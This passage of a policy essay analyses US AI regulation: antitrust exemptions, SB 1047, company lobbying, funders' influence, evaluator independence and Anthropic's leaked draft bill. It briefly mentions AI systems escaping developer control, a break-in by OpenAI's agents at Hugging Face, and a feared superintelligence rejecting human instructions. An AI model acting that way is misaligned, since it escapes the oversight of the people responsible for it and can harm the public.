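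The Justice Department would have to keep notices of these agreements confidential and could use them only to decide whether to seek an injunction. A startup that lost access to a model might therefore not learn that its suppliers had agreed to withhold it. The bill does not require the government to approve an agreement before it starts, and it sets no end date. Congress could fix most of these problems by extending the ban on boycotts and market division to agreements to delay, requiring a summary of each notice to be published, and making every agreement expire after some months unless the companies file again.

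### Open weights in exchange for antitrust protection

The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank in New York, would attach a condition to the antitrust exemption. Its paper *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes that any laboratory claiming the exemption should commit to publishing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each has passed an independent risk evaluation. The laboratories could cooperate at the frontier on safety and preventing theft, and everyone else would get a steady supply of American models to build on.

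Chinese open-weight models made up 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, compared with 36.5% for American ones. American companies publish weights when it suits them, so a business that builds on an American open-weight model can't count on the next version being open too. Closed laboratories don't publish even their old models, partly because they fear distillation. Hosting companies compete on price to offer Chinese models, which makes those models cheap, and the Manhattan Institute wants more American models to benefit from the same competition.

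This proposal addresses entrenchment more directly than any of the testing bills. Leading companies could still gain by cooperating, but they would have to give their competitors something in return. Their response would also reveal something about their motives, because a laboratory that wanted the exemption for safety might accept this condition, while one that wanted less competition would probably find it too demanding.

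Under the proposal, however, a laboratory would owe the public a model only once that model had passed the evaluation, so one that preferred not to publish would have little reason to make its model pass. It could keep the antitrust protection by saying each year that its weights were still too dangerous to release. To prevent this, the evaluator would need the power to set a lower level of capability that the laboratory could safely meet, and to end the protection if the laboratory released nothing. The released models would also have to be good enough to compete with Chinese ones, safe to publish and harmless to their developers' intellectual property. The Manhattan Institute admits that the range of models that would meet all these conditions is narrow. There might be no such models if the best Chinese open-weight models became more capable than an American evaluator would consider safe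 to release.

### Designs that would entrench the leaders less

A capability threshold is the most obvious improvement on compute and revenue thresholds, and Anthropic's June framework would eventually move to one. It would cover a dangerous model from an efficient developer and exempt a harmless one from a large company. Mishcon de Reya's lawyers add that such a test is easier to justify in law than a rule aimed at openness, because regulators generally focus on foreseeable harm. The difficulty is that somebody has to test a model to find out whether it needs testing. Concordia AI and Z.AI propose a simplified check for models well behind the frontier, which would limit this extra work. A short public set of screening tasks that a developer could run in a day would be enough, with a full examination only for models that did well on it.

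Capability thresholds also let a law keep up with the most advanced models without burdening every company behind them. The leading company would be the first to reach each of Amodei's thresholds, which NDTV Profit describes as checkpoints, and would have to work out how to satisfy it. If it published its methods, followers could copy them and pass more cheaply. If it kept them secret, each follower would have to invent its own safeguards, and the checkpoint would become a barrier to entry. A law could therefore require a company that passes to publish enough about its safeguards for others to reproduce them, except for details that would help an attacker.

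Public money can remove the fixed cost. Government testers at CAISI and UK AISI have already examined Kimi K3. A levy on the largest developers could fund a bigger programme, so that developers would not choose and pay their own examiners. The Food and Drug Administration offers a partial model. It charges more than $4 million to review a new drug supported by clinical data, but waives the fee for a small company's first application. The AI testing agency could also test exempt developers on request, which would give a startup the certificate that cautious customers might want.

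Free tests don't help much if developers have to wait a long time for them. A legal deadline helps, but its effect depends on what happens when the agency misses it. If the model stays blocked, an understaffed agency protects the companies that already have products on sale. If the developer may release it anyway, as in OpenAI's June plan, delay can't shut anyone out. But a dangerous model may then get through because the testers ran out of time, and its release can't be undone if the weights are open.

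As a compromise, the developer could offer the model as a monitored service once the deadline passed, and the agency would get a further fixed period to decide on the weights. Moonshot AI and Z.AI have already chosen to release models in roughly that order. The startup would have some income during the second period, and the agency could still act before anyone downloaded a copy. An open-weight developer would have to pay to run or rent a service for a while, but hosting companies could run it on the developer's behalf.

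Appeals matter more to a small company because it may have only one model to defend. When the Commerce Department took Fable 5 offline in June, Anthropic had the money and public attention to negotiate its return in 18 days. A startup in the same position would need written reasons, access to the test results and a ruling within weeks. A year-long court case would be useless even if the startup won, because the model would be out of date. The agency should still be able to hold a model back during the appeal, at least where the harm could not be undone, but it should have to show its evidence early. Competitors should have no right to take part, since the existing airlines used that right to argue that no new airline was needed.

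## What companies and advocates have lobbied for, and who pays them

The companies that safeguards like these would bind have lobbied over AI bills since 2023, and they will partly determine whether Congress adopts such safeguards. Their letters to legislators are better evidence of what they want than their essays, because a bill that might pass can cost or save them money. Until 2026 the leading American companies mostly resisted binding tests, with Anthropic a lukewarm exception. Since June 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI have both asked for compulsory federal testing, though they disagree about what should happen when a model fails.

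| Company | California's SB 1047 (2024) | Later state bills | Federal rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Asked for amendments, then wrote that the benefits "likely outweigh" the costs | Endorsed SB 53; backed the Massachusetts version with tests every six months | Opposed a ten-year freeze on state AI laws in 2025; now wants an agency that can block models |
| OpenAI | Opposed | Asked California to accept European or federal commitments instead; backed the Massachusetts version without the tests | Proposed licensing in 2023; in June 2026 proposed tests that could not stop a launch |
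| Google | Opposed | Not established | Asked in 2025 for federal law to override state rules on frontier models |
| Meta | Opposed | Not established | Not established |
| Microsoft | Opposed | Not established | Endorsed licensing in 2023 |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Opposed | Not established | Wants federal law to override state rules on developing models |

In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that a new federal agency should license the most capable AI models and be able to revoke those licences. People who expect large companies to want strict rules have quoted his testimony ever since. Microsoft endorsed licensing later that month. Congress was not close to passing a licensing bill at the time. In August 2024, when California's legislature was about to pass a bill that required much less than a licence, both companies opposed it.

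### The fight over SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It was the first bill to divide open-source advocates from AI safety advocates on a large scale, and many of the arguments of 2026 began there. The final text, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. No such model was publicly known at the time. Developers would have had duties at several stages:

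- Before training, they had to secure the model against theft, make sure they could shut it down, and write a safety protocol that included a testing procedure.
- Before release or commercial use, they had to assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm", record the tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, and take reasonable care over safeguards.
- From 2026, they had to hire an independent auditor every year and send the attorney general a signed statement of compliance.

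A developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". The term covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from certain cyberattacks or from a model committing crimes with little human oversight, as well as other harms of similar gravity. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, which is a simple form of the marginal-risk test. If a violation caused injury, damage or an imminent threat to the public, the attorney general could seek up to 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, and up to 30% for later violations. If the compute cost $100 million, the maximum penalty would be $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one.

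Under SB 1047, developers would have tested their own models. No agency would have tested the models or approved their release, so the bill was much weaker than what Amodei proposed in 2026.

Open-source developers worried most about the shutdown clause. Nobody can switch off copies that other people have downloaded, so the clause, read literally, would have outlawed publishing the weights of any covered model. An early version tried to exempt such copies, but the California Chamber of Commerce complained that the exemption was hard to interpret and did not go far enough. In June 2024 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) narrowed the clause to exclude modified copies outside the developer's control, and its staff wrote that the open-source community could "rest easy". The final text limited the shutdown requirement to models "controlled by a developer".

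Developers of open-weight models no longer needed a kill switch, but they still had to take reasonable care that neither the original model nor modified copies would cause critical harm. Their protocol had to describe how the tests dealt with later changes, such as someone removing the safeguards. Anyone who spent over $10 million and used a very large amount of compute to retrain a covered model would become the developer of a new one. The original developer had to anticipate changes below that level. For example, before releasing a covered model, Meta would have had to consider that someone might spend $1 million teaching it virology.

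Meta objected that nobody knew how to meet such a duty. Its letter, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*, accused Wiener of "creating a mandate to meet standards that don't exist". That complaint was fair in 2024, but a year later OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss did roughly what the bill would have required, so the duty was feasible, at least for a rich company. The bill would also have required testers to take safeguards into account "as appropriate", which might have given closed models the same advantage that open-source advocates fear from Anthropic's June framework.

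### Who opposed the bill, and why

Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024) wrote to Wiener in August that they supported responsible development but wanted the bill changed so that it wouldn't harm the open-source community. Several famous researchers objected more strongly. According to Fortune (2024), the critics included Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist; Andrew Ng, a founder of Google Brain; and the Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li. In Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*, Li said that the bill "might protect the Big Tech" at the expense of universities and small companies.

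Li feared that companies such as Meta would stop publishing weights to avoid liability, leaving people who could not afford to train their own models with nothing. The fear was reasonable, because the bill put duties on developers who published covered models and gave them no reward for publishing. But Big Tech did not see the bill as protection. Google told legislators that it would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment", according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024).

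Ion Stoica, a co-founder of the AI company Databricks, told The Markup that if the bill passed, foreign open models, probably Chinese ones, would overtake American ones within a year. The bill failed, and by early 2026 Chinese open-weight models had overtaken American ones in downloads anyway, though a law might have made this happen sooner.

The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) wrote the most detailed attack on the bill. It told Wiener that it held stakes in nearly 100 AI companies, including open-source developers. Some of its objections misread the bill. It claimed that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law, but the duties fell on developers, and a person who made small changes did not count as one. It also warned that three existing models exceeded a threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations. That threshold applied only to retraining a model that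 was already covered, whereas the three models had used that much compute in their whole training.

Other complaints from the firm were sound. When the firm wrote, the threshold for retraining had no minimum cost, and legislators later added the $10 million floor. It also objected that company officers would have to certify vague risks under penalty of perjury, and the final text required only a signed statement. But its claim that startups routinely exceeded the $100 million limit is doubtful, because its evidence was that many had raised that much from investors, not that they had spent it on a single model.

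Large companies also argued that SB 1047 would create a barrier to entry. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade association, told the Assembly committee that the bill would "entrench the largest incumbent players". The committee's list of opponents also included the main associations of the software and computer industries. If established companies had wanted the bill as a barrier to newcomers, their trade associations would probably not have campaigned against it.

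OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill, arguing that the federal government should regulate frontier models because chemical and biological risks are matters of national security and state laws would vary. It also warned that companies might leave California. Wiener replied, in Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024), that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision. He was nearly right, because although OpenAI objected to state officials enforcing safety protocols, it never argued that the protocols were a mistake. Two former employees, William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, said they were "disappointed but not surprised", according to DailyAI's *Whistleblowers criticize OpenAI’s opposition to AI safety bill*.

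### Who supported it, and how Anthropic changed it

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, supported the bill. Its sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and the youth group Encode Justice. The service workers' union SEIU California also registered support. Kokotajlo valued the bill's whistleblower protections, which he thought would have prevented or exposed a breach of OpenAI's safety procedures that he said he witnessed in 2022. Elon Musk, whose company xAI was likely to train covered models, backed the bill shortly before the final vote.

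Anthropic first offered to support the bill if legislators amended it. It wanted them to drop the proposed Frontier Model Division, a new state office that would have issued guidance and accredited auditors, and to limit the state's power to act before any harm had occurred. Legislators dropped the office and greatly narrowed the power. Under the June version, developers would have needed an auditor's certificate before releasing a model, starting in 2028. The final version required a yearly audit but did not require developers to follow the auditor's recommendations.

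These changes are among the clearest evidence that a leading company has weakened an AI safety bill. Anthropic (2024) says that legislators adopted many of its amendments, though its letter doesn't establish who was responsible for dropping the certificate. Anthropic spent the summer of 2024 asking for looser rules, which fits the fear that companies will weaken regulation better than the suspicion that Anthropic wants strict rules to shut out competitors. But on 21 August, the same day that OpenAI wrote to oppose the bill, Anthropic told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. It called the burden "feasible" for companies like itself and said the bill largely exempted smaller ones.

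In the letter, Anthropic also argued that rules should stay flexible while the science was young, and that more prescriptive ones might make sense "in as little as 2-3 years". It expected serious misuse to become possible within one to three years. Just under two years after the letter, Anthropic had changed its mind and called for compulsory testing, close to the timetable it had given.

### Why the governor vetoed it

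Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message (Newsom, 2024), he argued that a threshold based on size and cost could give the public a "false sense of security", because a small, specialised model might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model, whether or not the setting was risky. He agreed with Wiener that the state couldn't wait for a catastrophe, and accepted that California might have to act alone.

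Newsom's reasons have little in common with the companies' objections. The companies said the bill covered too much, while he mainly complained that it missed dangerous small models. A law based on his argument would cover more startups. His message never mentions open source, so there is no direct evidence that its advocates changed his mind. But he described California as home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and he may well have given weight to their warnings about leaving.

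Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI could all have afforded to comply with SB 1047, and all four opposed it. The fight over the bill is therefore poor evidence for the claim that leading companies want costly rules because smaller rivals can't afford them. Startups may still have had reason to fear the bill, because a rule can harm every company it covers.

### What the companies asked for after the veto

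Wiener's next bill, SB 53, focused on disclosure. According to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, it required developers only to disclose whether they could shut a model down, while SB 1047 would have required them to be able to. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, and the version Newsom signed later that month did not require outside audits.

In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2025), asked Newsom to treat a developer as complying with state rules if it had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency such as CAISI. The European code helps companies comply with a binding law, but OpenAI's existing agreement with CAISI was voluntary, so under the federal option the company could have satisfied California without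 doing anything new.

Critics of weak rules would expect something close to this. But the company also asked California in the letter to exempt smaller developers and startups from requirements that "larger companies are in a better position to bear", which it would not have done if it were trying to burden its smaller competitors.

The companies also disagreed about whether federal law should override state law. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to shield companies from state rules if they cooperated voluntarily with federal testers, and Google asked for federal law to override state law on frontier models. That summer Congress considered a ten-year freeze on state AI laws. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, opposed it publicly, and the Senate rejected it 99 to 1. A single national rule would spare startups from dealing with fifty regulators, but OpenAI and Google wanted protection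 from state laws before Congress had passed a federal one.

A Massachusetts bill allowed a more direct comparison in the summer of 2026. Axios reported that Anthropic endorsed a version that required independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months, with public reports on the findings, and let the state attorney general sue companies that did not comply. A few weeks later OpenAI endorsed a version without these provisions. Anthropic's support for the stricter version of an actual bill is better evidence than an essay. But the tests would probably have been a small burden for Anthropic, since it already let outsiders examine its models.

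Two smaller California bills from 2025 concerned who checks AI systems. SB 813 would have let approved private bodies certify AI models, and AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to register with the state. None of these companies campaigned publicly over either bill as much as over SB 1047, so the bills are weak evidence of what the companies want.

Hot Air quotes a critic who compared Amodei's essay with sample legislation that Anthropic had circulated in Congress. The sample defined frontier models as those trained with 10^25 operations, about 1% of what the critic said the largest models now use. On its own, that threshold would be very low and would contradict Amodei's assurance that the rules are for frontier companies. Anthropic's June framework uses the same figure but adds a test of revenue or research spending, which exempts small companies. Legislators should check that any bill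 based on the sample includes the second test.

### OpenAI's signature on the open-weights letter

OpenAI signed the July letter in defence of open weights. That same month, Axios reported that OpenAI, like Anthropic, was warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance* adds that OpenAI was "said to still be lobbying against open weights", without identifying the source.

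The signature and the warnings are compatible, because the letter opposes only "premature" restrictions. OpenAI's spokesperson told Axios that the company regarded open source as a way of "democratizing access" within a national framework, but the company had not explained how that framework would work. OpenAI wrote similarly in 2024 that federal authorities were best placed to balance open and closed models. It has therefore fairly consistently wanted the federal government to decide, while remaining vague about what the decision should be. To show bad faith, a critic would need a draft or meeting record in which OpenAI asked for restrictions that the letter opposes.

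### Anthropic's delay and its dropped pledge

Amodei writes that Anthropic has at many points "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. His best recent example is the decision to delay pretraining of the next model by at least six weeks. If the model's release slipped by as much, the delay would use up about a third of a four-month lead over the best open-weight models.

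One sceptic quoted by Hot Air suggests that Anthropic missed its schedule and presented the delay as restraint. Outsiders can't rule this out, because they didn't know the schedule beforehand. The evaluators embedded at Anthropic could rule it out by confirming that the company was ready to start in November and chose to wait.

Anthropic's conduct in February 2026 counts against it. Its Responsible Scaling Policy had included a promise to pause development if its safeguards fell behind the dangers of its models. Transformer reported that a new version of the policy dropped the promise, and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Amodei could reply that a pause by one company achieves little when others carry on, which is also his argument for a law, but that was equally true when Anthropic made the promise. What had changed was mainly that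 keeping the promise had become more likely to require a sacrifice.

The dropped pledge is probably more informative than the delay. A company can choose to wait when waiting does it little harm, which may be true of six weeks. A pledge made in advance also binds the company when waiting would hurt it, and Anthropic gave up that constraint. This makes its voluntary measures less reassuring but strengthens the case for compulsory ones, since even a company that advertises its caution was unwilling to stay bound by its own pledge.

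### Checking Erickson's claims about the funders

Many people who allege regulatory capture also claim that Anthropic's investors created the movement that wants to regulate AI. Erickson's column in Townhall lists many such claims. Some are wrong, and others are true but prove less than he suggests.

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, led Anthropic's first large round of investment, the $124 million Series A, in 2021. Erickson mistakenly writes that Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, "led Anthropic's Series A", but Moskovitz was one of several other investors. The mistake doesn't refute Erickson's argument, because both men invested early and give heavily to AI safety groups.

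The column also says that "the people who own Anthropic" fund the movement demanding that Anthropic be regulated. Tallinn and Moskovitz are only two of its many investors. Google and Amazon have invested billions of dollars, and in November 2025 Microsoft and Nvidia agreed to invest up to $15 billion between them. All four companies signed the letter in defence of open weights. If owning part of Anthropic determined an investor's politics, its largest corporate investors should have been asking for mandatory testing.

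Erickson says that Moskovitz has spent over $1 billion on "AI safety advocacy". Whatever the correct total, his giving also pays for technical research, training courses and scholarships, much of which is not lobbying. Erickson himself cites one such scholarship, which Moskovitz's foundation gave in 2022 to Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. A scholarship from four years earlier is weak evidence that anyone arranged Coxon's resignation.

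He also reports that the first three accounts to spread Coxon's post belonged to people whose groups had received money through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which directs Tallinn's donations. If so, it isn't surprising, because Tallinn has funded a large share of the small organisations that worry about AI, and their staff would naturally share a resignation letter they agreed with. His figure that 76% of a sample of accounts reposting it were foreign is also unsurprising, since most users of a global social network live outside the United States. It means little unless the figure for an ordinary popular post is much lower.

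Still, the funding network is real and was visible during the SB 1047 debate. Fortune reported that the Center for AI Safety, whose sister organisation co-sponsored the bill, had received money from Open Philanthropy, then the main vehicle for Moskovitz's giving. Some other supporters had received money from Tallinn. Garry Tan, who runs the startup investor Y Combinator, dismissed the list as "EA just doing EA things". EA stands for effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and has long worried about AI.

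Tallinn and Moskovitz both supported AI safety work before Anthropic existed, which counts against the idea that they built the movement to enrich themselves. Tallinn co-founded a research centre on existential risk at Cambridge in 2012 and the Future of Life Institute in 2014, and Moskovitz's foundation made grants for AI safety. Both men more likely funded safety groups and invested in Anthropic because they believed AI was dangerous.

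Holding the shares could still influence these donors now. They might favor groups that want strict testing over groups that want to close the laboratories, perhaps without noticing. A critic could check the published lists of grants for this preference. The Future of Life Institute is a useful case because it signed the September letter asking for standards not written by companies, and it has also campaigned to prohibit superintelligence. A ban would presumably destroy much of the value of Tallinn's shares.

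A financial tie shows that someone has a motive and a way to exert influence, but not that the funder used it or that the recipient would have said anything different without the money. Critics of Fei-Fei Li could make the same kind of argument about her, because her Stanford institute takes money from Google and in 2024 she had just founded a company backed by Andreessen Horowitz. But she may have believed what she said about SB 1047, and her argument about open-source developers should be judged against the text of the bill.

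### How independent METR is

METR matters more than most recipients because Amodei named it as the kind of group that should supply embedded evaluators. Sacks said it was "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". METR began as a team at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit founded by Paul Christiano, who had worked with Amodei at OpenAI. The wider community is small, and family ties matter too. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company in 2025.

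METR relies on donations and says it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though they have given it free access to models and computing credits. This funding makes it more independent than an ordinary corporate auditor, whose clients pay for the audit. Its dependence on access may be a bigger problem than its donors. METR can't study an unreleased model without the developer's permission, and a developer that disliked a report could be slower to grant access next time, which the evaluators would know even if nobody threatened them.

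Government testers at CAISI and UK AISI have examined models from several AI companies. Hot Air is therefore wrong to claim that Anthropic has built or funded the only infrastructure capable of auditing these companies, so that any law would put its associates in charge. But few people are qualified to do this testing, and many of them have worked with each other or for the companies.

Erickson is right to ask who hired the evaluator. Anthropic currently chooses its own. The licensing in Amodei's proposed law would not by itself stop a company from picking the friendliest evaluator. A regulator could assign evaluators to companies, rotate them every few years, and bar anyone who held shares in an AI developer or had recently worked for the one under review. Under a similar rule in SB 1047, members of the Board of Frontier Models could not have a financial interest in any company the board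 regulated.

### The money behind the other side

The best-known defenders of open weights also have a lot of money at stake. Nvidia gains whenever cheap models lead more people to buy chips. In September 2026 it confirmed that it was buying Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, The Next Web reported. Microsoft rents out computers to customers running models of every kind, so it can make money from open-weight models it didn't train. Meta earns its profits from advertising, and cheap models reduce the power of any company that might otherwise charge it for AI.

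Microsoft is the hardest to classify, because it also owns a large share of OpenAI and has invested in Anthropic. It would gain if closed models became more profitable or if open-weight models became more popular. Its signature on the July letter is therefore better evidence of its preferences than Nvidia's signature is of Nvidia's, though a company with interests on both sides may just be keeping its options open.

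Investors and AI companies have also put money into elections. Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes what it regards as excessive AI regulation, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in backing, mainly from Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Meta set up its own committees, including one for state elections in California. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

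At those early dates, the opponents of strict rules had at least five times as much money as Anthropic had given. The comparison leaves out money each side raised later and the donors who fund safety research and advocacy. But it contradicts the idea that a rich safety lobby faced only a few volunteer programmers.

Brockman's political donations are hard to reconcile with the call for shared limits on AI that he and Altman published in November 2026. He may have changed his mind after the break-in at Hugging Face, or he may want federal limits and object only to state ones. If he still funds candidates who oppose binding limits at either level, legislators would have good reason to give his donations more weight than the call he published.

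## What the capture charge has done to AI safety advocacy

AI safety advocates depend for information on the companies they want to regulate, because those companies control the unreleased models and employ many of the people who understand them. But whenever a company supports a safety bill, opponents can say that the bill must be good for the company. Public First Action, which backs candidates who favour AI safeguards, is easy to criticise on these grounds. According to Malone News, a newsletter that regards the push for AI rules as regulatory capture, the group took a second $20 million from Anthropic in July. The group's head, Brad Carson, also runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, which published the September letter asking the government to set safety standards itself.

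### One resignation and the theory of a single campaign

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic in a series of posts on X. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives" and that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. "This is not a marketing stunt," he added. NDTV's *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'* reports that he thought preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was right. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years at more than 10%, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. The posts reached 100 million people, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

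Coxon had spent three years at the two companies but only four months at Anthropic, where shares vest after six months. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up* reports that he told Axios he therefore had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. This is good evidence that he was sincere, but weaker evidence that he was right. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors. He worried about what would come later, because a company under pressure to race has "to cut corners", as he told Mills (2026) in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*. He told CNN that current models posed no risk of extinction, according to International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*. Despite Mills's headline, he was not a whistleblower in the usual sense, because he reported his colleagues'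 fears and his own forecast rather than misconduct.

Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published his first essay on pacing, and critics soon read the two events as parts of one campaign. Malone News sets out the fullest version of this argument. Sanders and Casar announced their bill to ban superintelligence on 3 September. On 9 September, the day after Coxon's resignation, OpenAI's Chris Lehane published an essay called "The AI Policy Window Is Open". On 10 September Barack Obama urged the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, to prepare a framework for AI. Amodei's essay followed on 12 September, and within hours Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had agreed with it.

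The documented evidence consists of dates and public statements. Lehane openly wrote that OpenAI intended to use the policy window. Malone News says that *The Wall Street Journal* published its story 18 minutes before Coxon's first post, which would mean that he had talked to a reporter beforehand, as people who resign in public often do. It also says that the *Journal* and TechCrunch reported that Coxon and his colleague Hubinger had timed their statements together. Even if they did, that would not show that Amodei or his company took part.

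The rest is inference, and some of it is poor. Malone News finds it suspicious that the Sanders–Casar bill came five days before the incident its sponsors cite to justify it, but later in the same article it says they cite the July break-in by OpenAI's agents, which happened well before the bill. It also argues that rival chief executives could not have agreed with Amodei in an afternoon without advance notice. They may have had notice, but endorsing an essay on X takes a few minutes.

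The supposed campaigners also want incompatible things. Sanders would outlaw what Anthropic is trying to build, Coxon accused Anthropic of recklessness, and Amodei rejects even a pause. Malone News concedes that its account doesn't depend on a central conspiracy. It relies on the political scientist John Kingdon's theory that people keep proposals ready until a crisis gives them a chance to act. That theory explains the September sequence well, even if none of these people had spoken to each other.

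The newsletter's historical comparison is better. Chicago's large meatpackers had supported federal inspection since 1891 because it reopened European markets to their products. When Congress tightened inspection in 1906, the large packers made sure that the Treasury kept paying for it. Their smaller competitors also had to meet the new requirements. The large packers evidently gained, but buyers also got inspected meat, and few people who tell this story today want to abolish inspection.

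Coxon left the company, gave up his shares and attacked his employer by name, which is most of what a critic could ask of an independent witness. Malone News still counted him as part of the industry's campaign. Advocates who keep their distance from the laboratories to escape the capture charge can expect the same treatment from critics who reason this way.

### The draft bill that turned advocates against Anthropic

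Five weeks later, many safety advocates were making a version of the charge themselves. On 16 October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, the Commerce Department would then have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, and no other agency could halt a model on its own.

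*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) found the draft weaker than the Frontier Act in two main ways. Outside evaluators could certify themselves, with no licence and no common standard. Blocking a model would also be much harder, because the judge would not have to defer to the department or the evaluators and would have to consider the harm a blocking order might do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who said the bill made him "viscerally angry", noticed that it did not tell the judge to consider the harm from not blocking the model.

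The draft would also have overridden the frontier-AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. In June Anthropic had written that states should keep full authority "absent a strong federal law", as The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* recalls. In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, the newsletter writer thezvi thought the company was using the last weeks of a Republican Congress to get rid of important state laws in exchange for some transparency and little enforcement. He concluded that Anthropic was more afraid of the government having power over it than of the government lacking power over everyone else.

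Anthropic had some reason for that fear. The administration had banned it from the Pentagon in February and forced its best models offline in June. Charlie Bullock of LawAI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the Frontier Act. He pointed out that the emergency shutdown and rule-making powers Anthropic had cut back were the ones a president who disliked one company could most easily abuse. Hashim also credited the draft with better provisions on security and on automated AI research. But protection against an arbitrary president doesn't explain why evaluators should certify themselves. Bullock expected that auditors without licences would compete to offer the cheapest, least bothersome audit.

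Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, soon said that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The principles Amodei set out in November, six weeks after the leak, included licensed evaluators, stricter state laws and a power to block models before any danger was imminent. The advocates' anger probably contributed to this change. The midterm elections in between also made a federal override of state laws much less likely, so Anthropic may simply have dropped a demand it could no longer win.

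### Coalitions that cross party lines

The October quarrel divided the laboratories from some of their most frequent allies. Both parties are also divided. Among Republicans, Senator Josh Hawley has introduced a bill to make AI developers and operators liable for harm, and Steve Bannon, a close ally of the president, has called for federal action. Other conservatives fear the agency more than the models. Among Democrats, Representative Yassamin Ansari wants the new Congress to begin with a pause and a ban on superintelligence, while Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed wants an independent agency with powers like the Food and Drug Administration's, according to MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress*.

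| Coalition | What it would accept | What it resists |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier laboratories that want regulation | Tests by government or licensed evaluators | A ban or an indefinite pause |
| Safety groups that work on legislation | The Frontier Act or something stronger | Overriding state laws in exchange for weak federal ones |
| Progressives who want a ban, such as Sanders, Casar and Ansari | A pause now and a permanent ban on superintelligence | Plans that let the race continue more slowly |
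| Conservatives who fear AI, such as Hawley | Liability and compulsory federal evaluation | Leaving safety to the companies |
| Conservatives and investors who fear the regulator, such as Sacks and Friedberg | Punishment for misuse; in Erickson's case, product liability | Government approval before release |
| People who fear a cartel or concentrated power | Cooperation on safety under strict conditions, such as publishing open-weight models | Private agreements between competitors about pace |
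| Chip and cloud companies with open-source developers | Public evaluation tools and rules against demonstrated harms | Early restrictions on publishing weights |

Several of these camps use antitrust arguments for different ends. Sacks uses them to oppose any coordinated slowdown, while the Manhattan Institute would allow one if the public got open-weight models in return.

More of these positions include liability than any other measure. Hawley and Erickson want it, Amodei would keep it, and Representative Lori Trahan has drafted the CLAIM Act, which would let people sue in federal court when an AI system does something that would be unlawful if a person did it. A liability law may therefore attract a broader majority than a testing law, though it would do less about catastrophes.

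Some critics of regulation also share more of the advocates' fears than one would expect from the argument. Sacks has said his biggest worry is a company that trains a superintelligence to think of itself as a new species, free to reject human instructions. He called this "a recipe for Frankenstein", according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). An alignment test would check for something quite similar. Sacks and the advocates disagree mainly about whether a government agency should run the test.

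### The voluntary accord and the president's refusal

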